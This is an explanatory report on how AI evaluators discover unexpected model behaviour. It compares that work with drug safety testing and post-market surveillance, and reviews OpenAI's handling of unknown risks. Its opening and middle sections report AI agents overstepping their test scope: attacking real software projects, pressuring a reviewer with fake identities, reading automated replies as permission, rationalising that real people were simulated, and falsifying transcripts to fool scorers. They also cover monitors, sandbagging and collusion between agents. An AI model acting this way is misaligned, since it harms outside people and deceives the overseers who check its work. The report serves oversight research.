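AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed malicious code for a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's reviewer. The reviewer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

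Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs, but this rate is unreliable because the runs affected one another. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

On July 28, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. They had general monitoring but were not monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran. They stopped every run within about an hour of the alert.

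AISI accepts that its own choices contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed without leaving the intended scope. But agents also left the scope in some runs where the instructions were correct. AISI is introducing live monitoring, tighter controls on internet access, and checks that every task has a permitted solution.

### How the behaviour came to light

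OpenAI learned from outside testers how its models had behaved in their tests. OpenAI (2026) says that on August 3, nine days after the evaluation began, AISI told it about GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions. On July 29, Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, had reported a separate case in which an OpenAI model broke into a real website whose address happened to match the name of a fictional target. Irregular had also connected its exercise to the internet by mistake.

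| Route to discovery | Where it worked | How soon | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network monitoring | AISI's cyber ranges | Three days after the behaviour began | Cheating that stays inside the test, as in METR's tasks |
| Review of old transcripts | Anthropic's exercises | About seven months in the January case | Runs that nobody includes in the search |
| Notice from outsiders | Hugging Face, and OpenAI's models at AISI and Irregular | After the models had acted on outside systems | Behaviour that affects nobody outside, or that victims do not trace to an AI model |

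Network monitoring was the fastest of the three, but it shows only that something unusual has happened. AISI still had to read the agents' transcripts to learn what they had done and why. Reports from outsiders come too late to prevent the harm and depend on the outsider recognising what they have seen. At first, the reviewer who refused the malicious code could not have known that a government evaluation had produced it.

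### Reading the transcripts

Systematic transcript reading means examining the full record of every run, by hand or with a program, as well as its score. It adds exploration to a targeted test. The testers set the task and the pass mark, but the model chooses its own steps, and a reader can search those steps for strange behaviour that nobody listed beforehand. The only extra work is the reading, since the runs are already done.

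The network alert led AISI staff to a malicious code proposal in one run. They found the rest of the 19 actions by scanning the transcripts of all the runs and having experts analyse them. AISI has also released software for this work, including Transect, which it describes as a way for evaluators to follow what an agent did, choose what to examine closely, and check their interpretation against the transcript.

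Exploration becomes narrower at a larger scale. Nobody can read 481 million transcripts, so Anthropic first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which discarded 98% of them. The filter suited Anthropic's question, but it probably also discarded any transcripts in which a model misbehaved without going online. The search was therefore targeted, even though the collection was very large and varied.

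The search found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but that result is compatible with a true detection rate of only about half. The people running the search also already knew about those four. A better check would be to plant some altered transcripts without telling the searchers, as the auditing games do with models.

Transcripts can also be wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, by making it look as if they had run a different command. All the observed falsifications were small, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people, but a person reading those passages would also have been misled.

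A complete transcript can also mislead its reader. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model repeatedly claimed to be in a simulation and the monitor concluded from this that nobody was at risk. Anthropic's staff had made much the same mistake in July. Readers therefore need to compare what a model did with the evidence it had, and give less weight to its explanation.

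Finally, people reading transcripts can find only behaviour that occurred in those runs. If GPT-5.6 Sol's true rate of misbehaviour was one run in 35, there would be about a 36% chance of seeing none in another 35 independent runs.

### Had anyone anticipated it?

In most of these cases, assessors had listed the risk but did not test for it that time. Several developers already listed loss of control as a risk, but the people running the exercises were measuring hacking skill.

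Anthropic had described milder forms of both faults in earlier system cards, and it does not consider the incidents a new kind of misalignment. But it had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real. The omission is a gap in the list of behaviours if the list should also include the circumstances that bring them out, and otherwise a gap in the testing.

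AISI had considered the danger of giving agents internet access and judged it acceptable for earlier models, but it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. A rule requiring a new review for each generation of models would have helped more here than being better at imagining possible dangers.

The Hugging Face attack comes closest to something nobody had imagined. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it had surprised her. But the general idea was familiar, since in January Anthropic had added seed instructions to Petri about AI agents colluding with one another. The agents' willingness to fail their own tasks to benefit others is a better candidate for an unknown unknown.

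Supporters of threat models could correctly argue that a proper list would have covered all of this, and that a deliberately impossible exercise, safely cut off from the internet, would have exposed most of it. But the right exercise is much easier to identify afterwards. If a test may or may not have each of ten features, such as a broken target, open internet access or a clear statement of scope, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and a team can try only a few. Software testers face the same difficulty with bugs that appear only when several conditions coincide. In the 2026 incidents, mistakes in the setup produced combinations that nobody had chosen to test.

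### From a surprise to a measurement

Once AISI knew that a model might attack outside software projects to finish a hacking task, it could build a test for that behaviour. In September 2026 it published results from a simulation that included outside projects and people, which nobody had asked the models to attack. Help Net Security reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack (corrupting software that the target relies on) in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off OpenAI's hacking filters, which are meant to block this behaviour.

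AISI then changed the instructions to explicitly limit the exercise to a list of local systems. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack, so unclear instructions cannot be the whole explanation.

The results are difficult to reconcile with OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI found that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. The two organisations ranked the models in opposite orders on what sounds like the same tendency.

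Both sets of results could be accurate, because they come from different situations. A model may do well on tests that resemble the failures its developer trained it to avoid and badly on others, as can happen when red-team prompts are reused after a fix. Whether this explains the gap is unknown, but the possibility is a reason to run tests the developer did not design and to be cautious about a figure of 0%.

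The 29.2% also depends on details of the simulation. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the other two models never did. The automated reply was to use its best judgement, and the model sometimes treated that as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The rate might have been lower if the simulation had included a person who said no.

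AISI says the main limitation is that the model may have recognised the simulation, a problem also seen with Petri. It also notes that a test based on past incidents cannot reveal failures that earlier models never showed, and calls finding those an "urgent and open technical question".

### What changed by the end of 2026

In October, AISI published a longer study of why Mythos 5 had attacked. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reran the July evaluation in simulation. The model often gave invalid reasons for believing that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other providers showed similar but less pronounced results.

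According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers repeatedly edited Mythos 5's summary of its work so far to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation, but the attack rate did not fall. In Anthropic's own replays of the incident, Mythos 5 went on to attack in 83% of runs started from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

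Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model writes that it suspects a simulation. Their results support this, because Mythos 5 also wrote that people were simulated when it had good reason to think they were real. The reasoning does not apply to good behaviour, which may be a response to recognising the test.

METR has called for independent investigations into the causes of incidents like these. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

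Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that AISI also decided to run future evaluations without internet access. In December, it ran tests this way on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months building. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted route for an attacker. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished.

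Another mistake in the setup affected those results. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's explanation that the models began with more access to internal systems than it had intended. This time the error made the task easier, so the test shows less than AISI had hoped about whether the models could get in from outside. It could not expose anyone else to an attack because the internet was switched off.

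Switching off the internet has a cost for discovery, since an isolated test cannot show what a model would do with a real connection.

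## Drug safety: required tests before approval, open-ended surveillance after it

AISI took about two months to turn an unexpected attack into a repeatable test. Drug regulators have also turned unexpected harms into required tests for decades. Before they approve a drug, its maker has to test it for kinds of harm that earlier drugs caused. After approval, regulators search doctors' reports and patients' records for harms that nobody predicted.

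### The allergy medicine behind a heart test

In the 1980s, many people with hay fever took terfenadine (sold in the US as Seldane) because it did not make them drowsy. In 1989, doctors at a naval hospital in Bethesda, Maryland, described a patient who had developed torsades de pointes, a potentially fatal heart rhythm disturbance, while taking it. According to *QTc prolongation assessment in anticancer drug development*, this case alerted doctors to the danger that drugs not intended for the heart could disturb its rhythm.

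A warning sign of the danger is a longer QT interval on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. The QT interval, usually about 400 milliseconds (ms), is roughly the time the heart's main chambers take to fire and recharge. Recharging depends on potassium leaving the heart's cells through the hERG channel. Terfenadine blocks that channel, which slows recharging and lengthens the QT interval.

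Most patients came to no harm because the body quickly turns terfenadine into fexofenadine, which does not block the channel. *Beyond Body Weight* reports that some of the others had also taken the antifungal ketoconazole or the antibiotic erythromycin, or had drunk grapefruit juice. All of these slow the conversion, so terfenadine built up in their blood.

Pater (2005), in *Methodological considerations in the design of trials for safety assessment*, reports that cardiologists measured ECGs during terfenadine's development, apparently by eye or with callipers, and found no lengthening of the QT interval. This was very weak evidence of safety, because the method was crude and people taking terfenadine alone probably had little of it in their blood.

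Terfenadine left the US market in 1998. *25 Years of Cardiac Ion Channel QSAR* recounts that companies withdrew at least three other drugs for the same reason between 1997 and 2001. Researchers later found that all four blocked the hERG channel. In 2005, sixteen years after the case in Bethesda, the International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, issued two guidelines on testing new drugs for this effect.

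### A laboratory assay and a study in volunteers

Scientists run the laboratory test on cells engineered to carry the human hERG channel. They measure the current through the channel at rising concentrations of the drug and estimate the concentration that would block half the current. The safety margin is that concentration divided by the concentration in patients' blood. For nirmatrelvir, the antiviral in Paxlovid, the estimated margin was at least 173. Three comparison drugs that do lengthen the QT interval had margins of 3, 22 and 59.

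The test in people is the thorough QT study. *FDA's insights* (Ji, Johannesen and Garnett, 2025) describes its design from inside the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Healthy volunteers take the new drug at a dose that produces the highest blood levels patients are likely to reach, including when another medicine slows its removal from the body. Researchers compare their QT intervals, corrected for heart rate, with those of volunteers on a placebo. Regulators worry about an average lengthening of about 5 ms. They count a study as negative if the upper end of the confidence interval is below 10 ms.

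The volunteers also take moxifloxacin, an antibiotic known to lengthen the QT interval slightly, as a positive control to show whether the study can detect such an effect. Under the FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026), a negative result from a thorough QT study counts only if the study detected the positive control's effect and could have detected an effect of about 5 ms.

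A positive control addresses Barnett and Thiergart's complaint that nobody knows how much an AI test can detect. AI testers could use a similar control by running the test on a model already known to have the ability. That would show that the tasks and scoring work, but not that the testers had drawn out everything the new model can do. The drug study has an advantage here because the same kind of healthy heart responds to both the control drug and the new one.

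A drug that fails the study can still reach the market. The result determines whether the company needs more ECGs from patients in later trials. Of the 424 reports on QT testing that the FDA reviewed between 2016 and August 2024, 70 concerned drugs that lengthened the QT interval.

The threat model also determines which drugs need a thorough QT study. Monoclonal antibodies and large targeted proteins are unlikely to interact with the hERG channel, so the FDA does not expect the study for them unless other evidence points to a risk.

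### Safe drugs that fail the test

Ji and colleagues report that no drug has left the US market because of torsades de pointes since the FDA adopted the guidelines. Four withdrawals in about five years, followed by none in two decades, is good evidence that the tests work. They have probably worked mainly by leading companies to drop suspicious compounds early.

Some of those compounds may have been safe. *25 years of applying the 3Rs principles in safety pharmacology* credits hERG screening with effectively eliminating the risk of approving drugs that cause the arrhythmia, but criticises it for also flagging drugs that don't. Verapamil, a heart medicine, is the standard example. It blocks the hERG channel but rarely causes the arrhythmia, because it also reduces a calcium current that works in the opposite direction, as *Integrating drug effects on individual cardiac ionic currents and cardiac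 action potentials* explains. The threat model was wrong for such drugs because it included the assumption that blocking the channel reliably leads to an arrhythmia.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate drugs would cause the arrhythmia, and a test catches all 50 but also flags 20% of the other 950, which is 190 drugs. Nearly four in five of the flagged drugs would then not cause it. Real figures are hard to find because a company that abandons a compound early rarely learns whether it would have been safe. Regulators therefore get much better feedback about missed dangers, which eventually show up in patients, than about safe drugs that were abandoned. Ji and colleagues also mention a concern among scientists that so much attention to the QT interval could lead companies to overlook other harms.

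In 2013 researchers began an international project to test drugs on several heart channels instead of one. Since late 2015, regulators have also let companies assess the effect in humans by using ECGs from early trials to plot the change in the QT interval against the level of drug in the blood. Companies can skip the positive control if the trial reaches about twice the highest level expected in patients. Thorough QT studies fell from 75% of the reports the FDA reviewed in 2016 to 41% in 2023. In the remaining studies that used this analysis, the median number of participants fell by 35% to 67%, depending on the design.

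The latest revision, which the FDA published in October 2026, also covers drugs that are too toxic for healthy volunteers, as many cancer drugs are. Without a positive control or supporting laboratory evidence, regulators are reluctant to conclude that such a drug has no effect. Even if the upper end of the confidence interval is below 10 ms, they conclude only that the true average effect is unlikely to be as large as 20 ms. When AI developers report that a model failed to show an ability, they rarely limit their claim in this way to what the test can support.

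### What no events in 3,000 patients means

Trials before approval are partly open-ended, because doctors record whatever goes wrong. But trials are small and short, and the patients often differ from those who will later take the drug.

Suppose 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain reaction. If each patient's chance of the reaction is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce no cases 5% of the time solves

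(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

If none of the *n* patients in a trial has a particular reaction, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3/*n* for large *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 3,000 patients, the limit is 1 in 1,000, so if a million people then took the drug, up to 1,000 of them could have the reaction. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence would take about 300,000 patients with no cases.

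This "rule of three" gives an upper limit and does not estimate the likeliest rate. If 300 patients have taken a drug without liver damage, the limit is 1 in 100, even if the drug never harms the liver. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that using the rule to assign a frequency can therefore make an unobserved reaction look more common than it is.

The limit also assumes that the researchers would have noticed every case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If doctors recognise only half the cases, the limit doubles to 1 in 500.

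Trials are even worse at detecting an increase in a condition that also occurs without the drug. Suppose 3,000 patients take the drug and 3,000 take a placebo, and there are 39 heart attacks in the first group and 30 in the second. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of nine. But if the drug caused it, that would be three extra heart attacks per 1,000 patients, three times the limit that the rule gives for a reaction that no patient had.

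### Reports from doctors and patients

In the late 1950s and early 1960s, pregnant women in dozens of countries took thalidomide, a sedative that also relieved morning sickness. More than 10,000 babies were born with severe defects, most visibly of the limbs, before doctors in Germany and Australia linked the defects to the drug in 1961. Governments responded by setting up spontaneous reporting systems, which let doctors, and later patients, report any reaction they suspect a drug has caused, without anyone having to list the possible reactions in advance.

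The FDA's database received 1.8 million reports in 2017, according to *Implementation of Signal Detection Capabilities in the Sentinel System* (2018), a workshop guide from Duke-Margolis, a health policy centre at Duke University. That is too many for any team to find patterns by reading them, so statisticians screen every pairing of a drug and a reaction. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a reaction with the share for all other drugs.

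| | Reports of this reaction | All reports |
|---|---|---|
| The drug | 20 | 500 |
| All other drugs | 100 | 50,000 |

In this invented example, the reaction appears in 4% of the drug's reports (20 / 500) and 0.2% of the others (100 / 50,000), so the ratio is 0.04 / 0.002 = 20. If the drug had the same share as the others, there would be one report instead of 20. The 95% confidence interval comes from the logarithm of the ratio:

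ln 20 ± 1.96 × √(1/20 − 1/500 + 1/100 − 1/50,000)

This gives a range of about 12 to 32. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* uses a typical set of thresholds for a signal: a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases, a chi-squared statistic (a measure of how far the counts depart from chance) of at least 4, and a lower limit above 1. The example easily meets all four.

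A ratio of 20 does not mean that the drug makes the reaction 20 times as likely. The database does not record how many people took the drug, so the 20 reports could come from 1,000 patients or 10 million. Most reactions go unreported, and news coverage of a suspected danger can cause a surge in reports about one drug.

The ratio also depends on what else people report about the drug. If patients had filed another 9,500 reports of nausea with this drug, the reaction would make up 20 of 10,000 reports, the ratio would drop to 1, and the signal would disappear, although the drug was as dangerous as before. The ratio depends on the choice of comparison drugs too, and *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* describes a pilot study that calculated the ratios within each area of medicine.

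The most serious bias in spontaneous reporting is that somebody has to suspect the drug before filing a report. *Methods for safety signal detection in healthcare* (Arnaud, 2017) gives the example of rofecoxib, a painkiller that caused heart attacks. Heart attacks are common, so doctors had little reason to blame a painkiller for one. Spontaneous reporting therefore works best for reactions that are strange or quickly follow a dose, and poorly for a small rise in a common disease. Human red teamers have a similar bias, because they tend to report only what strikes them as wrong.

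### Searching thousands of diagnoses at once

A 2007 US law required the FDA to build a system that looks for harm from drugs without waiting for reports. That system, called Sentinel, uses the records of health insurers and hospital networks. Each organization keeps its own data, runs the same programs on it and shares summaries. The records show who received a drug and when, and which illnesses doctors diagnosed afterwards, whether or not anyone suspected the drug of causing them.

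A program that tests a harmless drug against 6,000 diagnoses at the 5% level will raise about 300 false alarms by chance. It could require much stronger evidence for each diagnosis, but related diagnoses overlap, so setting the threshold as if all 6,000 were independent would make it miss real harms.

The tree-based scan, which the statistician Martin Kulldorff proposed in 2003 for monitoring disease, handles both problems. It arranges diagnoses in a tree, with related ones close together. In an example from *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data*, paralytic ileus, a condition in which the bowel stops moving, is a single leaf on the large branch for diseases of the digestive system. The scan cuts the tree at every possible point and checks whether the diagnoses beyond the cut are more common than expected among people who took the drug. It can therefore find an excess of one rare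 condition or a small rise spread over many related ones.

The program then takes the cut with the strongest excess and tests whether chance could explain it. It generates 9,999 random data sets in which the drug has no effect and runs the same search on each (Sentinel Initiative presentation, 2017). If 50 of them contain a stronger excess than the real data, the real result ranks 51st out of 10,000, which gives a P value of 0.0051. The search has as many chances to find a coincidence in each random data set as in the real one, so the comparison already corrects for multiple tests.

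Yih, Kulldorff and colleagues (2021) used a version of this scan in *A Broad Safety Assessment of the 9-Valent Human Papillomavirus Vaccine*. The study covered 493,089 doses of a vaccine against the virus that causes most cervical cancers, and followed recipients for up to a year. The scan also searched for stretches of days after vaccination when a diagnosis was unusually common compared with the rest of the follow-up.

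Almost all the signals reflected changes over time unrelated to the vaccine, such as the seasonal rise and fall of many illnesses. The only plausible signals were minor reactions such as headaches and sore arms in the first two days, some as rare as one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about five cases in the whole study. The scan found no specific serious harm, and Yih and colleagues conclude that this should reassure people.

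This is a much stronger null result than open-ended testing of AI models can usually provide, because the sample was large and the scan covered every branch of the tree and detected very small effects in the same data. However, the scan would be less sensitive to a harm that developed slowly over months than to a sudden cluster in the first two days, which is the easiest pattern to find.

It is also only partly open-ended. The researchers could find an illness they had not suspected, but only if it was on the tree and a doctor had diagnosed it in the person who received the vaccine. A scan of the mothers' records would have missed thalidomide's harm, because the diagnoses were in their babies' records. The Sentinel Initiative's *Signal Identification in the Sentinel System* lists an ongoing project on scanning in pregnancy.

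### From signal to decision

A signal is only a reason to look further. For example, a scan might find more liver injuries than expected among people taking a new diabetes drug. Sentinel has separate stages for detecting, refining and evaluating such signals.

Detection ends with that finding. Medical reviewers then check whether the injury has an explanation other than a new drug risk, such as a known side effect or the diabetes itself. The FDA can drop the signal, keep monitoring it, or pursue it further.

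In refinement, analysts ask a specific question, such as whether liver injury is more common with the drug than with another drug for the same condition. They run ready-made programs on the Sentinel data, which is faster than designing a new study. If the excess disappears, the FDA can close the matter, and if it persists, the agency can warn doctors while it investigates further.

Evaluation is a full epidemiological study designed to determine whether the drug causes the injury. The FDA can then take no action, change the drug's label, restrict its use or seek its withdrawal. The 2007 law also lets the agency order companies to carry out safety studies and change labels.

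The FDA can warn about a serious danger before the last stage. It also weighs a drug's benefits. In 1992 it required a prominent warning about terfenadine's danger to the heart, but the drug stayed on sale for several more years. The FDA moved to withdraw it only after approving fexofenadine, which relieved allergies without that danger.

Directed and open-ended searches can also run side by side. The Sentinel Initiative's *HPV9 Vaccine Safety Surveillance Using TreeScan* presents the vaccine scan as one part of a programme that also monitors events already suspected and conducts tailored studies of particular ones. The FDA built the tools for refinement and evaluation before those for detection. An agency would gain little from more signals if it had no way to check them, and an AI developer would likewise gain little from collecting thousands of red-team transcripts without experts to assess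 them.

Duke-Margolis points out a problem with using one database for every stage. A signal that arose by chance will look real if analysts test it on the data that produced it, just as testing a model on saved red-team prompts overstates its failure rate. Analysts can search half the records and test the result on the other half, but this leaves fewer patients for each step and doesn't remove systematic errors. If doctors give a drug mainly to sicker patients, both halves will show the same misleading excess of bad outcomes. Analysts need a different comparison group or another source of data to rule that out.

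### Where the comparison with AI models fails

A medicine hardly changes after approval, so ten years of records still apply to the drug that patients take today. Nine years passed between the first recognised terfenadine case and the drug's withdrawal. During the Cambridge laboratory trial, four new frontier models came out within eight weeks. If regulators took years to confirm that an AI model was harmful, its developer would often have replaced it by then.

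AI developers also have no equivalent of a patient's record. Insurers store each prescription and diagnosis with a date and a standard code, and can compare the same person before and after a dose. A developer may keep a log of what a user asked, but usually does not know what the user did with the answer or whom it affected. A developer that has published its model's weights may not even have the log. European rules now call for post-market monitoring by some AI developers, who have to start without an agreed list of outcomes to search for.

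The mathematics of surveillance also depends on harms arriving one patient at a time. After 20 reports of a rare reaction, regulators can protect the next million patients. If an AI model helps somebody start an epidemic, the first case of misuse could be the catastrophe, and there might be no earlier cases to count. Testing for such harms has to come before release. The rule of three is of little use here, because no developer can watch thousands of potential attackers to see whether any succeeds.

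Many other AI harms, such as bad medical advice, fraud, and chatbots that encourage delusions, are more like drug side effects because they affect people individually and in large enough numbers for patterns to emerge. For these harms, developers and regulators could borrow directly from drug safety, starting with a place to send reports and a fixed procedure for checking them. Near misses could also provide warning of the rarer dangers. When the software reviewer refused the malicious code from the AISI evaluation, nobody was harmed, but testers learned what to look for next.

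## OpenAI's "unknown unknowns" workstream and the provisions of other developers

After the terfenadine cases, regulators could ask every drug company to test for the same harm. AI developers, by contrast, mostly write their own lists of severe risks in their safety frameworks and decide when to add to them. In December 2023, OpenAI promised in its framework to keep searching for risks that its list had missed, but the version it published sixteen months later did not include that promise.

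### The 2023 promise

The four categories of catastrophic risk in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and model autonomy, which covers a model's ability to act, copy itself and do AI research without human help. OpenAI described these as a minimal set of "tripwires", meaning that any catastrophe its staff could reasonably imagine would involve at least one of them.

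OpenAI accepted that the list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". It therefore made the search for "unknown unknowns" one of the framework's five key elements, with a dedicated workstream and this procedure for adding a category:

1. The Preparedness team, which ran the company's tests for catastrophic risk, watches for new risks. If it finds one, it drafts new wording for the framework and summarises the evidence for and against the change.
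2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff, assesses the case.
3. The group's chair sends the case to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive has chosen, who decides.
4. The board can overrule the decision.

The team also had to send all of these people a monthly report.

OpenAI gave far less detail about how it would find new risks. It promised to follow research and to monitor misuse of its products. Following research reveals risks that others have already described, and monitoring misuse reveals them only after release. The company also planned to use the results of outside red teaming, but it did not commit to any amount of open-ended testing before a release.

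The idea fit awkwardly into the framework's sample scorecard, which has a row for each of the four categories and a fifth for "Unknown Unknowns". OpenAI rated the fifth row "Low" both before and after safeguards, though all the ratings were only illustrations. For the other four rows, OpenAI also sketched tests that might support a rating, such as comparing biologists who had a search engine with biologists who had a search engine and GPT, but it sketched none for "Unknown Unknowns".

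It is hard to see what such a test could be. If the team found a serious new risk, it would no longer be unknown and would need its own row, so the fifth row could hardly show anything but "Low". A reader could not have told whether the rating followed a thorough search or no search.

### What the workstream produced

OpenAI had already asked the public how someone might misuse its models catastrophically. Its Preparedness Challenge, launched in October 2023, offered $25,000 in API credits to up to ten people with the best ideas. Neither version of the framework mentions the challenge.

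The 2025 list gives some idea of what the workstream contributed. Its two levels are Tracked Categories, which OpenAI tests for before every major release, and Research Categories, which it only studies.

| Category in 2025 | Level | Place in the 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Part of weapons of mass destruction |
| Cybersecurity | Tracked | Same category |
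| AI self-improvement | Tracked | Part of model autonomy |
| Long-range autonomy | Research | Part of model autonomy |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Research | Part of model autonomy |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research | Part of weapons of mass destruction |
| Undermining safeguards | Research | Partly covered by tests for deception, under persuasion |
| Sandbagging | Research | None |
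| Persuasion | Removed | Its own category |

Six of the eight categories are old ones that OpenAI kept or split up. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported new categories for models that could copy themselves or hide their abilities, but the 2023 version already included self-replication under model autonomy. Only sandbagging had no clear predecessor, and researchers had published on it before OpenAI added it. OpenAI does not attribute the sandbagging category to the workstream.

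On this evidence, the workstream found no unknown unknowns in the strict sense. This null result has very little value because OpenAI's framework does not show who searched, for how long or by what method.

### Five tests for a tracked category

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a risk has to pass five tests to become a Tracked Category.

| Test | What OpenAI requires | What it tends to exclude |
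|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable route from the AI ability to severe harm | Suspicious behaviour that nobody has yet linked to a harm |
| Measurable | Evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm | Risks nobody knows how to test |
| Severe | Death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Smaller harms, however common |
| Net new | The same actor could not have done it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Harms that AI makes only slightly easier |
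| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can repair it | Gradual harms that society could reverse |

The first two tests require a threat model and a way to measure the danger, which testers lack when exploration first finds something. Suppose a tester in early 2026 had noticed AI agents giving up on their own tasks to help other agents, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face. The tester could have imagined a route to severe harm, but would have had no established way to measure how far a thousand agents would go. The risk would have failed the "measurable" test even if everyone at OpenAI had agreed it was alarming.

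OpenAI moved both nuclear and radiological risks out of its tracked list, although it expects nuclear risks to be much more severe than radiological ones. It explains that a nuclear weapon needs materials few people can get, that the relevant expertise is classified, and that nobody can study the subject fully outside a classified setting. The difficulty of getting the materials is a good reason to think the risk is lower, but the secrecy is only a reason to think that OpenAI cannot measure it.

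There is still a sensible argument for the test. Under OpenAI's rules, a model that reaches the "High" level in a tracked category needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development. Without a test, staff would have to judge from intuition whether a model had reached either level, and a company under commercial pressure would probably settle most disagreements in favour of releasing.

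OpenAI uses the same answer for two different questions: whether a risk deserves attention, and whether the company can already measure it. Drug regulators treat these questions separately. When a cancer drug is too toxic for the usual heart study, they still treat heart risk as a concern, but they accept weaker evidence and limit what the drug's maker may conclude from it.

OpenAI does something similar for sandbagging. If it cannot get a model to show its full ability, it may use a cautious upper estimate of that ability. It could do the same for other risks it cannot yet measure.

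Requiring new risks to pass all five tests also makes it hard for them to get onto the list. If OpenAI's staff had an 80% chance of correctly passing a real danger on each test, and the five judgements were independent, the danger would make the list only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). This exaggerates the problem, because the judgements are surely not independent and a rejected risk can still become a Research Category. But it shows how requirements that are each reasonable can together keep most new risks off a list.

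### What a Research Category does

OpenAI can use its Research Categories for risks that someone has noticed but cannot yet test. The only formal requirement is that the capability could cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI promises to develop a threat model, work on ways to measure the capability, and share summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group then decides whether there is enough evidence to recommend a change.

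This hybrid pipeline is reasonable because an exploratory finding can become a regular test. However, it has no deadline, and OpenAI describes the listed consequences only as potential responses. For two of the five categories, the responses apply only when a model is already "High" or "Critical" in a tracked category. For example, a model that tends to undermine safeguards would need safeguards that work despite that tendency, but only if it scored at least "High" in biology, hacking or self-improvement.

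The 2025 version also assigns nobody to look for new entries, whereas the 2023 version made a named team responsible for proposing changes. OpenAI draws on its own research and on advice from academics, industry bodies and the US government, and reviews the framework at least once a year. The Safety Advisory Group considers proposed changes.

The safeguards requirement has a similar gap. To show that a model with a "High" capability is safe enough, OpenAI has to address "all plausible known vectors" for severe harm. A reviewer could therefore approve a model because every known vector has been addressed, even if someone exploring the model for a week might have found another.

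### Was OpenAI right to drop it?

OpenAI published a log of 12 key changes with the new version. In it, the company explains why it moved persuasion elsewhere, gave less priority to safety drills, and stopped using the ratings "low" and "medium", but does not mention the unknown-unknowns workstream. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most", which is perhaps the closest the company comes to explaining the workstream's absence.

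There is a good case for the removal, since a company cannot give a risk level to something it has not identified, and outsiders cannot check a promise to look for unknown risks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, credits the new version on similar grounds with a more sensible structure and clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together. It still calls the whole "underspecified and totally inadequate", especially for the risk that a model acts against its developer's wishes.

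Others objected to the loss of coverage, particularly the removal of persuasion. Axios noted that OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" in that category. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that society could hardly cope with a model that met the old "Critical" threshold, one able to talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. He also asked OpenAI's o3 model to assess the argument, and it recommended restoring persuasion at least as a Research Category.

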